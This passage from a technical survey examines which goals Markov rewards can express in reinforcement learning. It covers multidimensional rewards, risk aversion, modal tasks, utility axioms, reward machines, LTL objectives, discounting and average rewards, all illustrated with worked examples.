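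Skalse and Abate show that, except in degenerate cases, a Markov reward also cannot express the goal of putting one objective strictly first and using the next only to break ties, or the goal of maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold.

A designer can express more goals by keeping several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) accepts a policy if its expected return on each reward reaches a set threshold. Two rewards are enough for the exclusive-or example. In the tablet version, one reward gives 1 per tablet with a threshold of 2, and the other gives −1 per tablet with a threshold of −8. Together they require the discounted number of tablets to be between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, that number is 0 for "never", 4.74 for "evening only", 5.26 for "morning only" and 10 for "both", so only the middle two policies pass, as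 the goal requires.

Miura proves that some set of rewards and thresholds can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones unless the visit counts of an unacceptable policy are a weighted average of those of acceptable ones. For deterministic policies, this fails only when an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical visit counts. The number of rewards needed is at most the number of unacceptable policies, which can be very large.

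### Aversion to risk

A cautious agent might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this preference by applying a function that flattens out as the return grows, such as the square root. The certain option is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average.

Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can have returns equal to such a function of the old returns, provided that γ is at least 0.5 and the old returns are not all the same. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, their returns can differ only in the choice of zero and unit. With the square root, gaining 5 is worth 2.24 to an agent that has nothing but only 1 to an agent that already has 4, so the value of a step depends on what the agent has gained before.

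Bowling and colleagues give an example where this affects behaviour. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If the first amount comes from a fair coin toss, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first amount always gives a total of 1. If the agent scores each policy by its average total minus more than twice the variance, the second policy is better, but the agent has to remember the first amount to follow it.

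Skalse and Abate's proof covers every possible sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. They acknowledge that a designer may be able to choose rewards that express risk aversion if the environment branches like a tree and never returns to a state. Like the rewards fitted to one map of the junction, these would not carry over to a different environment.

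### What could have happened

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. One of their examples is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must avoid any state from which it couldn't get back to the start, even though it never has to go back.

A robot that starts in the hall of a building could do useful work in the cellar. In one building the cellar door opens from both sides, while in another it locks behind anyone who goes in. The work is worth doing only if the robot remains able to return. The robot should therefore prefer going down and staying there to work in the first building, and staying in the hall in the second.

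A robot that goes down and stays there passes through the same states and takes the same actions in both buildings, so any Markov reward gives it the same return in both. The same is true of a robot that stays in the hall, so no single Markov reward can rank the two policies correctly in both buildings.

For any one environment, an ordinary Markov reward can rank policies as a modal task requires, but no single reward can do so in every environment unless the task is only trivially modal. In the second building, the designer can penalise entering the cellar, but this requires identifying every state from which the robot can't return. Skalse and Abate argue that this defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to let agents pursue tasks in unknown environments.

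Memory doesn't solve this problem, because the robot's entire history is the same in both buildings. Linear temporal logic can't express the instruction either, since its formulas only describe what actually happens along a trajectory. Skalse and Abate point out that a related language, computation tree logic, can express many statements about what is possible.

They also explain why a designer might want modal tasks. If an agent trains in a simulation that underestimates some dangers, telling it to avoid states from which it could quickly reach a dangerous state may be safer than telling it to avoid only the dangerous states. They sketch a method in which the agent separately learns how well it could return to the start from each state, and gets no reward for its main task when it enters a state from which it cannot return. They have not implemented or tested the method.

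### What the results assume

Abel and colleagues treat γ and the transition probabilities as fixed, but they show that changing either doesn't make the exclusive-or task expressible. Comparing policies from every state, instead of only from the start, doesn't make it expressible either.

The restriction to deterministic policies matters more. Suppose the patient tosses a coin every morning and every evening to decide whether to take a tablet. This gives one tablet a day on average, but on half the days the patient takes two or none. The expected visit counts are halfway between those of "morning only" and "evening only". Any set of rewards and thresholds that accepts both of those policies must therefore also accept the coin tosser, so Miura's solution works only if random policies are excluded.

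A designer who puts safety strictly before speed can express that goal as a reward more easily if they rank only deterministic policies. A finite environment has finitely many of these, so a large enough weight on safety ranks them all correctly. Skalse and Abate's negative result applies because they also rank random policies, whose expected safety can differ by such small amounts that no weight is large enough to rank them all correctly.

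The test also requires a finite environment whose transition probabilities the designer knows, because the visit counts can't be computed otherwise. Abel and colleagues leave infinite and uncertain environments to future work. They also keep the state description fixed, and note that letting rewards depend on history raises the question of whether the states must also change.

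## Is the limit in expected utility, or in the assumption that rewards add up over time?

Expected utility can express the junction goal if the outcomes are whole trajectories. A trajectory has a utility of 1 if the agent reaches B and has visited A before its first visit to B, and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected utility is then its probability of achieving the goal. This is 1 for an agent that goes to A and then to B, and about 0.55 for the coin-tossing agent that leaves C for A about 55 per cent of the time, although every Markov reward with γ = 0.9 gives these two agents the same expected return.

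These preferences therefore satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The same method works for any yes-or-no condition on trajectories, and some people worry that it is too permissive.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, has a different reservation, which is that a trajectory records what happened but not what the agent risked. Suppose a carer gives an injection without checking for consent, but the patient had already agreed to it. The trajectory may be the same as a careful carer's, yet many people would judge the two carers differently. The careless policy's expected utility reflects the risk, because that policy sometimes leads to injections without consent, but the utility of the single trajectory can't reflect it.

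### Writing any utility as a sum

Addition is not the obstacle either. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition t after a history h as the change in utility it brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

When we add these rewards along a trajectory, every utility cancels except the final one and the starting one. In the junction, the agent gets 1 when it first arrives at B, provided it has already been to A, and 0 at every other step. The total is 1 for a successful trajectory and 0 for any other.

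Anyone who accepts the four axioms can have a reward whose expected sum matches their preferences. But this reward may depend on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. The junction goal becomes impossible to express once we also require each reward to depend only on the latest transition.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues express that requirement as an axiom about preferences, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·L for the transition t followed by the lottery L. The axiom holds if there is a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each transition such that, for all lotteries L and M over histories,

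1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·L) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) M ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·M) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) L

where ∼ means that the person is indifferent between the two sides. In terms of utility, this amounts to

u(t·L) − u(t·M) = γ(t) × (u(L) − u(M)).

Putting the same transition in front of two lotteries may weaken the preference between them, but can't reverse it or create one where there was none. When γ(t) is 1, the axiom means that if two histories are equally likely, the person doesn't care which of them has t put in front of it, since t is just as likely either way.

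The junction goal violates the axiom. Let t be the move from A back to C, L the move from C to B, and M the move from C to A. Then t·L is the history A, C, B, which has a utility of 1. The other three histories, t·M, L and M, have a utility of 0. The left side of the axiom has an expected utility of 1/(1 + γ(t)), which is at least one half, and the right side has an expected utility of 0, so no choice of γ(t) makes the agent indifferent between them.

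Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some utility function of the following form represents them, with a utility of 0 for the empty history:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

To derive the Markov reward, they take L to be a single history h and M to be the empty history, in which nothing happens. The axiom then reduces to u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), and they define r(t) as u(t). A move's reward is thus the utility of making only that move. No single move in the junction achieves the goal, so every reward would be 0, and so would every return.

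The tablet example fails in a similar way, because taking the morning tablet reverses the preference about taking the evening one. Bowling and colleagues trace the failures of both the exclusive-or task and the agent who penalises variance to this axiom.

Their theorem ranks histories, and ranking policies requires a further assumption. They assume that a person finds one policy at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, the person always finds the histories it produces at least as good. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that, under this assumption, the preference can switch back and forth for a long time before it settles. The assumption causes no difficulty in the junction, because an agent that visits A and then B has succeeded after three moves.

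### From memoryless preferences to sums

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) add one of three conditions to the four axioms. Each condition is stronger than the one above it in the table and gives a simpler utility function.

| Condition | What it requires | Resulting utility |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past never changes which continuation is better | u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
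| Additivity | The past doesn't change how much better it is either | u(t·h) = r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting and final states matter | u = φ(final state) − φ(starting state) |

*Memorylessness* is the condition that, for any history τ ending in a state and any lotteries L and M over what happens from that state on, τ·L is at least as good as τ·M exactly when L is at least as good as M. In the junction, an agent at C can go straight to B or go to A and then to B. At the start, only the longer route achieves the goal, so the agent prefers it. Once the agent has been to A and returned to C, both routes achieve the goal, and an agent that cares at all about saving time prefers the direct one. Its preference between the same two continuations has reversed, which violates memorylessness.

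The proof uses the fact that a person's utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. If preferences are memoryless, the utilities of L and of t·L rank continuations the same way, so they can differ only by a shift, which is the reward r(t), and a positive scale factor, which is the multiplier m(t). This is the same form as in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, except that m(t) can be greater than 1.

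*Additivity* compares lotteries that share a history in only one branch. Suppose one lottery gives τ₁·L with probability p and N otherwise, and another gives τ₁·M with probability p and K otherwise. Replacing τ₁ with any other history τ₂ that ends in the same state must not change which lottery is better. To prove that the multiplier is then 1, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start with an even chance of h or stopping at once. By Additivity, the agent is indifferent between adding t before h and adding it before stopping. This gives ½u(t·h) = ½u(t) + ½u(h), so u(t·h) = r(t) + u(h). The agent can therefore plan each part of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts already fixed. The formula has no discount factor, but a chance that the process ends after each step has the same effect.

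Under *path-obliviousness*, changing the starting state and the whole route makes nothing better or worse, as long as the final states have the same probabilities. Any two trajectories with the same starting and final states are therefore equally good. This suits chess or freestyle swimming, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics or diving, where judges score the performance.

### Discounts that depend on the move

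Pitis reaches the same general form as memorylessness by another route. The objects of preference in his 2019 paper are "prospects", each consisting of a state and a policy to follow from then on. He assumes that preferences between prospects don't depend on the time or on the history, and calls this Markov preference. To the four usual axioms he adds three more:

- *Irrelevance of unrealisable actions*: two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
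- *Dynamic consistency*: before taking an action, the agent ranks the policies it might follow afterwards as it will rank them once it has taken the action, before it learns which state the action leads to.
- *Horizon continuity*: what the agent does after n steps matters less and less as n grows.

The result is U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × the expected value of U(s′, Π), where Π is the later policy and s′ is the next state. The main step in the proof uses dynamic consistency, which makes the utilities before and after the action rank later policies the same way, so again they can differ only by a shift, R, and a positive scale factor, Γ. The discount Γ depends on the state and action, and it can exceed 1 as long as the distant future eventually counts for less.

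Pitis argues that a fixed discount factor excludes some reasonable preferences. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. He assigns utilities to seven routes. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit five of them put the other two in the wrong order, and no other fixed discount factor works either. He also proves that there is always a reward with a fixed discount factor that makes the best policy optimal, although it may misrank other policies.

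Varying the discount makes more goals expressible. Suppose a round trip to A earns 1 and multiplies the value of everything afterwards by 0.9, while a round trip to B earns 2 and multiplies it by 0.1. If the agent makes exactly two round trips, AB returns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, compared with 2.2 for BB, 2.1 for BA and 1.9 for AA. The right order, A then B, is strictly best, which is impossible with a fixed discount factor. The steep discount after B has almost the same effect as ending the task there.

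But this works only because the agent is limited to two trips. If it can continue forever, endless visits to A return 10, while one visit to A followed by endless visits to B returns 3. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if preferences are memoryless and every policy has a well-defined value, some optimal policy depends only on the present state. At C, such a policy can't send the agent first to A and later to B. The three failures also earn different returns, although they are equally bad under the original goal.

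### Is it irrational to care about the past?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find memorylessness reasonable in a Markovian world. They argue that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything relevant to comparing possible futures. The agent can't change the past, so it may seem pointless to let the past affect a choice between futures.

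Pitis gives another reason to impose some structure on preferences. Without strong assumptions about them, an observer could learn almost nothing about someone's future behaviour from their past behaviour, because every history could change what that person wants.

However, the argument from prediction has a gap, because a fact such as a patient's consent can matter to someone without affecting what happens next. A carer who waits for consent wants the whole course of events to be one in which consent came first. This isn't a wish to change the past, since her next action can still determine that.

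An agent with history-dependent preferences can keep to its own plans. If it were bound to abandon them, that would be a stronger defence. The junction agent plans at the start to visit A and then B, and when it returns to C it still wants to go to B. Some people do abandon their plans. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who takes the $100 when the hundredth day comes.

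*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states a dynamic consistency condition for preferences that depend on a variable summarising the past. If the agent would find one plan at least as good as another in every possible next state, with the variable updated, it must also find that plan at least as good now. In the junction, the variable could record whether the agent has visited A. Consistency over time therefore doesn't require memorylessness. According to Bowling and colleagues, the independence axiom already guarantees a similar kind of consistency, so the yes-or-no utility for "A before B" has it too.

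Pitis doesn't argue that rationality requires Markov preference either. He justifies it by saying that one can consider only choices at time 0, that the usual ways of scoring policies in an MDP imply it, that many learning agents can respond only to the present state, and that a suitable choice of states can make it true. To get such states, he groups histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences over what to do next, and treats each group as a new state. At C, the history in which the agent has visited only A would be in a different group from the history in which it has gone nowhere.

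The same person, with the same desires, can satisfy or violate memorylessness depending on how the modeller divides the world into states, which is good evidence that memorylessness is a modelling convenience. It is a sensible requirement when the state includes everything the person cares about, but whether it does depends on the person's goals and can't be determined from the laws of motion. Abel and colleagues write in their paper on the three dogmas that using a Markov reward forces a goal to obey all five axioms, and that the designer has to ask whether that is appropriate.

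### Combining goals with different time horizons

Rewards can also need memory when none of a person's separate goals depends on the order of events. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers someone who either works or plays each day. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a daily discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Working gives a reward of 0.3 with a daily discount factor of 0.9. The person values a plan by adding the two discounted returns.

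| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the person recalculates each day, the best plan will always be to play that day and start work the next. They will never start work, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He requires the combined preference to satisfy the four axioms and dynamic consistency, and to be indifferent between two options whenever every separate objective is. Each objective must have some influence, and the method of combining them must work for any objectives that individually satisfy the axioms. No method meets all these conditions if the objectives can have different discount factors.

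The proof starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights in every state. Pitis then calculates in two ways how much a difference between two later policies matters today. If he discounts each objective before adding them up, the first objective's share of the difference is multiplied by w₁γ₁, where w₁ is its weight and γ₁ its discount factor. If he adds them up before discounting, it is multiplied by w₁γ, where γ is the combined discount factor. The two results must agree, so γ₁ = γ. The same reasoning gives γ₂ = γ for the second objective, so the two objectives must have the same discount factor.

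Letting the weights depend on history solves this problem. After each step, Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. If both weights start at 1, then on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more before starting work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the person now starts work as planned.

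Pitis concludes that rewards must be non-Markovian even when all the separate objectives are Markovian, though the memory required can be very small. In this example the weights depend only on how many days have passed, so the agent only needs to keep count of the days. More generally, it needs one extra number for each objective.

One of the theorem's conditions is dynamic consistency, which Pitis himself questions over long periods. It requires every later decision to follow the preferences held on the first day, even if the person, or the generation making the decision, has since changed. He suggests a compromise in which the influence of earlier preferences gradually fades. He also leaves open the possibility that there is a single correct discount factor for every objective, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply.

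### When the order is an absolute constraint

Some goals about order conflict with expected utility itself. Suppose an agent cares about speed, but only as a tie-breaker, so that no saving of time can justify any extra risk of visiting B before A. Consider three outcomes:

- *Fast*: the right order in three moves.
- *Slow*: the right order in five moves.
- *Wrong*: straight to B.

The agent prefers Fast to Slow and Slow to Wrong. Continuity requires some probability p at which it is indifferent between Slow for certain and a lottery that gives Fast with probability p and Wrong otherwise. If p is less than 1, the lottery carries some risk of the wrong order, so the agent prefers Slow. If p is 1, the lottery always gives Fast, so the agent prefers the lottery. Since it is never indifferent, no utility function has an expected value that represents these preferences. This is true even of utility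 functions defined over whole histories, so adding memory doesn't help.

A designer could approximate the constraint by assigning a large utility to the right order, such as 1,000, and subtracting 1 for each move. Fast is then worth 997, Slow 995 and Wrong −1. The agent takes the gamble whenever p is above about 0.998, so it accepts up to a 0.2 per cent risk of the wrong order to save two moves. A larger utility reduces the risk the agent accepts but never brings it to zero.

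Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that if one drops continuity and keeps the other axioms, each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of a single one. People compare options by the expected value of the first number and use the second only to break ties. Here the first number would be 1 or 0, depending on whether the order was followed, and the second would be minus the number of moves. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this to MDPs and describe the resulting rewards. They assume memoryless preferences, though, so in the junction their rewards would remove the conflict with continuity but still couldn't express the order.

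Absolute priority also has a drawback. When every action carries some risk, exact ties are rare, so the tie-breaker hardly ever matters. The agent would take a million extra moves to reduce the chance of a mistake from one in a billion to one in two billion. Few carers treat consent that way, even if they firmly believe it comes first. For many such goals, a very large but finite weight on the order may be closer to what people want.

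Replacing the absolute constraint with a threshold causes a different problem, because the agent's preferences then violate independence. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues to the junction, the agent must get the order right at least half the time and, within that limit, should be fast as often as possible. An even chance of Slow or Wrong meets the threshold, while Wrong for certain doesn't, so the agent prefers the even chance. Now mix each option with an equal chance of Slow. The first mixture gives the right order 75 per cent of the time and is fast 25 per cent of the time. The second gives 50 per cent for each. Both meet the threshold, so the agent now prefers the second, which is fast more often.

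If a coin toss decides between the branches, this agent may go straight to B after tails only because heads would have led to the right order. Bowling and colleagues can imagine someone rejecting independence in general, but they find it much harder to accept that what an agent should do now depends on past events that could have happened but didn't.

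## Can the relevant history be added to the state?

A Markov reward fails in the junction because the agent has to act differently at C once it has been to A. If that visit leaves no trace in the world, such as a key, the modeller can add a record of it to the state.

### The junction with a memory

The standard construction has four steps:

1. List the events that matter to the goal. In the junction, these are arriving at A and arriving at B.
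2. Build a finite automaton that reads these events and updates a memory state, which records what the goal needs to know about the past.
3. Pair the memory state with the state of the world. The pairs are the states of a new MDP.
4. Assign a Markov reward to the pairs, and solve the new MDP by any ordinary method.

The junction needs one memory state for "A not visited" and another for "A visited". The designer also has to decide how the automaton handles a visit to B before A. Ignoring the visit fits the goal "A and later B", while treating it as failure fits the combined goal that also bans B until A has been visited.

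| Memory state | On arriving at A | On arriving at B, tolerant | On arriving at B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A not visited | change to "A visited" | no change | change to "failed" |
| A visited | no change | earn 1, change to "done" | earn 1, change to "done" |

Nothing earns a reward in the states "failed" and "done". With γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows:

| Visits | Tolerant | Strict |
|---|---|---|
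| AB | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AA | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0 |
| AAB | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| BAB | 0.656 | 0 |

The right order is now strictly best, even though the agent has no deadline. At C with A visited, going to B earns 1 at once, while returning to A first reduces that reward's value to 0.81. At C with A not visited, going to A gives a return of 0.81, and going to B gives 0.656 or 0, depending on the automaton. The best policy depends only on the current pair, so it is stationary in the new MDP, although it depends on history in the old one.

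The new process is Markov because the next memory state depends only on the current one and the latest event. If s is the state of the world and u is the memory state, the probability of moving to (s′, u′) after action a is the original probability of moving from s to s′ when the latest event takes the automaton from u to u′, and 0 otherwise.

The choice between the two automata affects what the agent does after a mistake. Suppose a move fails and the agent reaches B before A. Under the tolerant automaton, it goes to A and then returns to B. Under the strict one, every continuation gets a reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. A designer who prefers a clean success but still wants the agent to try after a mistake could add a memory state for "B visited too early" and give a reward of 0.5 for a late success. BAB would then have a return of 0.328.

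### From rewarded behaviours to reward machines

Modellers were adding variables to the state by hand before 1996, but Bacchus and colleagues pointed out that finding a good set, especially a small one, takes considerable cleverness, and they automated the process. In their method, the designer attaches rewards to formulas in a temporal logic that refers to the past, because an agent should be rewarded for what has actually happened. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it first.

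The main operators are "previously" (true at the last step), "once" (true now or at some earlier step) and "since". In the junction, the designer could reward the formula

B ∧ once A ∧ ¬previously(once B).

This formula is true when the agent arrives at B for the first time and has already been to A, so it expresses the combined goal. The shorter formula B ∧ once A would reward the agent again every time it returned to B. Bacchus and colleagues list several such variants for ordinary goals and requests, including rewarding only the first response to a request, rewarding any response within k steps, and rewarding faster responses more.

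Their algorithm determines what the state must record by computing what had to be true one step earlier. "Once A" is true now if the agent is at A now or if "once A" was true at the previous step, so the state needs only one yes-or-no fact to track it, however long the history. The algorithm labels each possible starting state with the relevant facts, then follows every possible move, adding new pairs of states and labels until it finds no more. Bacchus and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the resulting MDP is also optimal for the original problem.

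In a small worked example, the agent earns a reward if Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. The world has four states, one for each combination of P and Q. In the two states where Q is false, the label added to the state only has to record whether P was true one step ago, so each state needs two labels. In the two where Q is true, the label also has to record whether P was true two steps ago, so each needs four. The four states therefore become 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12.

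Reward machines let the designer build the automaton directly. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) defines one as a finite set of memory states with a starting state, a rule for how events change the memory state, and a rule for the reward. A separate labelling function determines which events have happened. The reward rule can give a whole reward function for each change of memory state, so a designer could reward an agent for saving energy on the way to A and for hurrying on the way to B. The two junction automata are simple reward machines, which give only a number for each change.

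In their example, an agent in an office has to bring coffee to a desk without stepping on any decorations. The machine has four memory states: no coffee yet, carrying coffee, decoration broken, and delivered. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) revised the definition so that some memory states end the task and the reward function depends only on the current memory state.

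### Using the machine to learn faster

A larger state space usually takes longer to learn, because the agent has to learn the best action for every pair. Toro Icarte and colleagues speed up learning by giving the agent access to the machine itself, not just the reward for each step as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose the agent goes from C to B before it has been to A. With ordinary learning on the pairs, the agent learns only that B earns nothing yet. But it can also look up what the same move would have earned in every other memory state, and so learn that B will earn 1 once A has been visited. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that standard Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, still finds an optimal policy with these extra experiences, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every pair.

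Another method splits the task into one subtask for each change of memory state. This can be fast, but it may produce a worse policy. In the office, the agent learns to fetch coffee from the nearest machine even if another is closer to the desk, because it learns the first subtask without regard to the next.

The designer can also reward progress without causing the endless trips to A that a Markov reward over places produced. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that a designer can assign any number, called a potential, to each state and add γ × (potential of the new state) − (potential of the old state) to every reward without changing the optimal policies. In the junction, suppose the potential is 1 while the memory state is "A visited" and 0 otherwise. The agent then earns 0.9 when it first reaches A, −0.1 for every further step before it reaches B, and 1 − 1 = 0 on reaching B. The trip C,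 A, C, B still returns 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81, and visiting A for ever still returns 0.9 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.

### How much memory a goal needs

If the agent must reach n subgoals in a fixed order, the automaton needs to record only how many the agent has reached, which takes n + 1 memory states, plus one for failure if the automaton is strict. If the agent can reach them in any order, the automaton has to record which ones the agent has reached, which takes 2ⁿ memory states.

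| Subgoals | Fixed order | Any order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

The number of pairs can be as large as the number of memory states times the number of world states. In the office, Toro Icarte and colleagues need five memory states for an agent that collects coffee and mail in either order and then delivers both. Four record what the agent has collected, and the fifth records that it has made the delivery.

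A short formula can also require a lot of memory. With the method of Bacchus and colleagues, a formula of length L can need up to 2ᴸ labels for each state of the world. For some goals, this exponential growth is unavoidable. An automaton that rewards the agent whenever P was true exactly n steps ago has to store whether P was true at each of the last n steps, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Bacchus and colleagues also describe a variant that always produces the smallest possible MDP, but its intermediate sets of formulas can grow doubly exponentially.

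Formulas that look ahead, as LTL formulas do, can need even more memory states. For an LTL formula of length n, the number of states in a deterministic automaton can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The formula may leave the agent several ways to succeed, each with its own set of remaining tasks. With n parts there can be 2ⁿ such sets, and the automaton may have to track any combination of them. This is the worst case, but the formulas for the junction need only three or four memory states.

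Describing the memory with separate yes-or-no variables takes less space than listing every combination. Twenty subgoals that can be completed in any order then need 20 variables, although a planner that treats each combination separately still has to handle over a million combinations. Bacchus and colleagues suggested using such variables in 1996, and *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) followed up with structured methods.

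Some goals need more memory than any finite automaton has. A reward machine can't express "visit B exactly as often as A", because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. If the difference stays within a fixed limit, the machine can track it with one memory state for each possible value.

If every attempt at the task has a maximum length, the relevant history can in principle be added to the state. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that a finite automaton can then produce any history-dependent reward that takes finitely many values. The proof assigns a memory state to each point on each possible trajectory, which requires far too many states for most tasks.

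### What discounting does without a deadline

Adding memory makes the reward for "A and later B" Markov, but the discounted return still differs from the probability of achieving the goal. A late success counts for less than an early one, so an agent may choose a faster plan that is more likely to fail.

Suppose one route visits A and then B in three moves but has a 10 per cent chance of permanent failure, while a safe route takes five moves. With γ = 0.9, the risky route returns 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 and the safe one 0.656, so the agent takes the risk. It chooses the safe route only if γ² exceeds 0.9, or γ is above about 0.949. If the risk were 1 per cent, γ would have to be above about 0.995. No fixed γ below 1 works for every risk and delay, so the designer would need to know the probabilities before choosing γ.

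*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes the same pattern in several methods that turn LTL formulas into rewards for learning agents. These methods add parameters, and the optimal policy for the resulting objective becomes optimal for the formula only as the parameters approach a limit they cannot reach. The paper therefore treats these objectives as proxies for the formula.

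Goals that never end conflict with discounting even more. An agent might have to keep returning to both A and B for ever, which in LTL is G(F A) ∧ G(F B). The agent's first thousand steps cannot determine whether it satisfies this formula. But with γ = 0.9, all the steps after the first 50 carry only about 0.5 per cent of the total weight in the return.

For such goals, Kasenberg and colleagues use a Rabin automaton, a finite automaton for infinite sequences. Whether it accepts a sequence depends on which memory states recur forever and which eventually stop occurring. They combine it with the MDP into a product that keeps as much of the history as the agent needs to act on the formula.

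### Which goals an agent can learn with a guarantee

An agent could try to avoid the problem by maximising the probability of satisfying the formula directly, but Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2022 that only some LTL goals can then be learned with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. These are the finitary formulas, whose truth is settled after a fixed number of steps. Under a PAC guarantee, the agent finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of interactions that depends on the size of the environment and the required accuracy but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

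The goal "A and later B within ten moves" is finitary, but "A and later B" isn't, because an agent that has not succeeded after a million moves may still succeed. A permanent ban on treatment without consent isn't finitary either, since a carer could break it at any time.

Without a deadline, a goal can be hard to learn. Suppose that after visiting A, the agent must choose between two corridors and can't turn back, though it can restart during training. In one corridor, each step has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to B, so with no deadline the agent is certain to get there eventually. The other corridor never leads to B. But after 10,000 steps of practice in each, there is a 99 per cent chance that the agent has seen no difference between them. However long it practises, the same would be true if the chance per step were small enough.

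With a deadline of 100 moves, the first corridor succeeds at most about once in 10,000 attempts, so the wrong choice barely lowers the agent's chance of success. Discounting has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, the first corridor is worth only about 0.00001, so the agent can learn a nearly optimal policy without finding out which corridor leads to B. Both changes make the goal easier to learn by giving almost no weight to successes that are hard to discover.

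The negative result applies when the environment's probabilities are unrestricted. If the agent knew in advance that every possible move in the corridors had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance, it could tell the corridors apart after a few thousand steps. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to add a deadline, accept a proxy, or know something about the environment, though agents may still learn such goals in practice without a guarantee.

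### Average rewards

Another approach is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite future, without discounting. In the junction, suppose the memory state "done" lasts for ever and gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent's average is 1 if it succeeds, no matter when, and 0 if it fails, so its expected average equals its probability of success. The safe route scores 1 and the risky one 0.9, so the agent chooses the safe one.

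Memory is also essential when the objective is average reward. With Markov rewards over places, events that happen only at the start don't affect the long-run average. An agent that visits A before B gets the same average as one that visits B before A if they behave alike from then on. If the state also records which place was visited first, the reward can differ at every later step, and so the averages can differ too.

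The ω-regular objectives are conditions on infinite sequences that finite automata can check, and they include every LTL formula. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that a reward machine can always translate such an objective into an average reward whose optimal policies are all optimal for the objective, while memoryless rewards sometimes can't. The paper also gives an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in the limit, even when the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. This is compatible with the result of Yang, Littman and Carbin, because convergence in the limit doesn't bound how far the agent is from optimal after a given number of steps.

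*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) applies average rewards to continuing tasks such as monitoring and industrial process control, where the agent learns during a single interaction that never restarts. A strict version of "A before B" fits that setting poorly, because an agent that visits B too early while exploring has failed permanently and can't use what it has learned.

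Average rewards have the opposite fault to discounting, because they ignore delay. An agent that visits A a thousand times before going to B scores as well as one that goes straight to B after its first visit to A. If time matters, the designer has to include it in the objective separately.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Memory, logic and averages each solve a different problem, which raises the question of whether any one of them can replace the others. Subramani, Williams and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settle the question for all 289 ordered pairs. Four of the 17 are closest to the junction:

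| Objective | What the agent maximises | Example of a ranking it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | expected discounted sum | one tablet a day, morning or evening |
| Reward machine | the same, with memory | every policy that eventually succeeds, ranked equally above those that never do |
| LTL formula | probability that the formula is true | fast above slow above failure |
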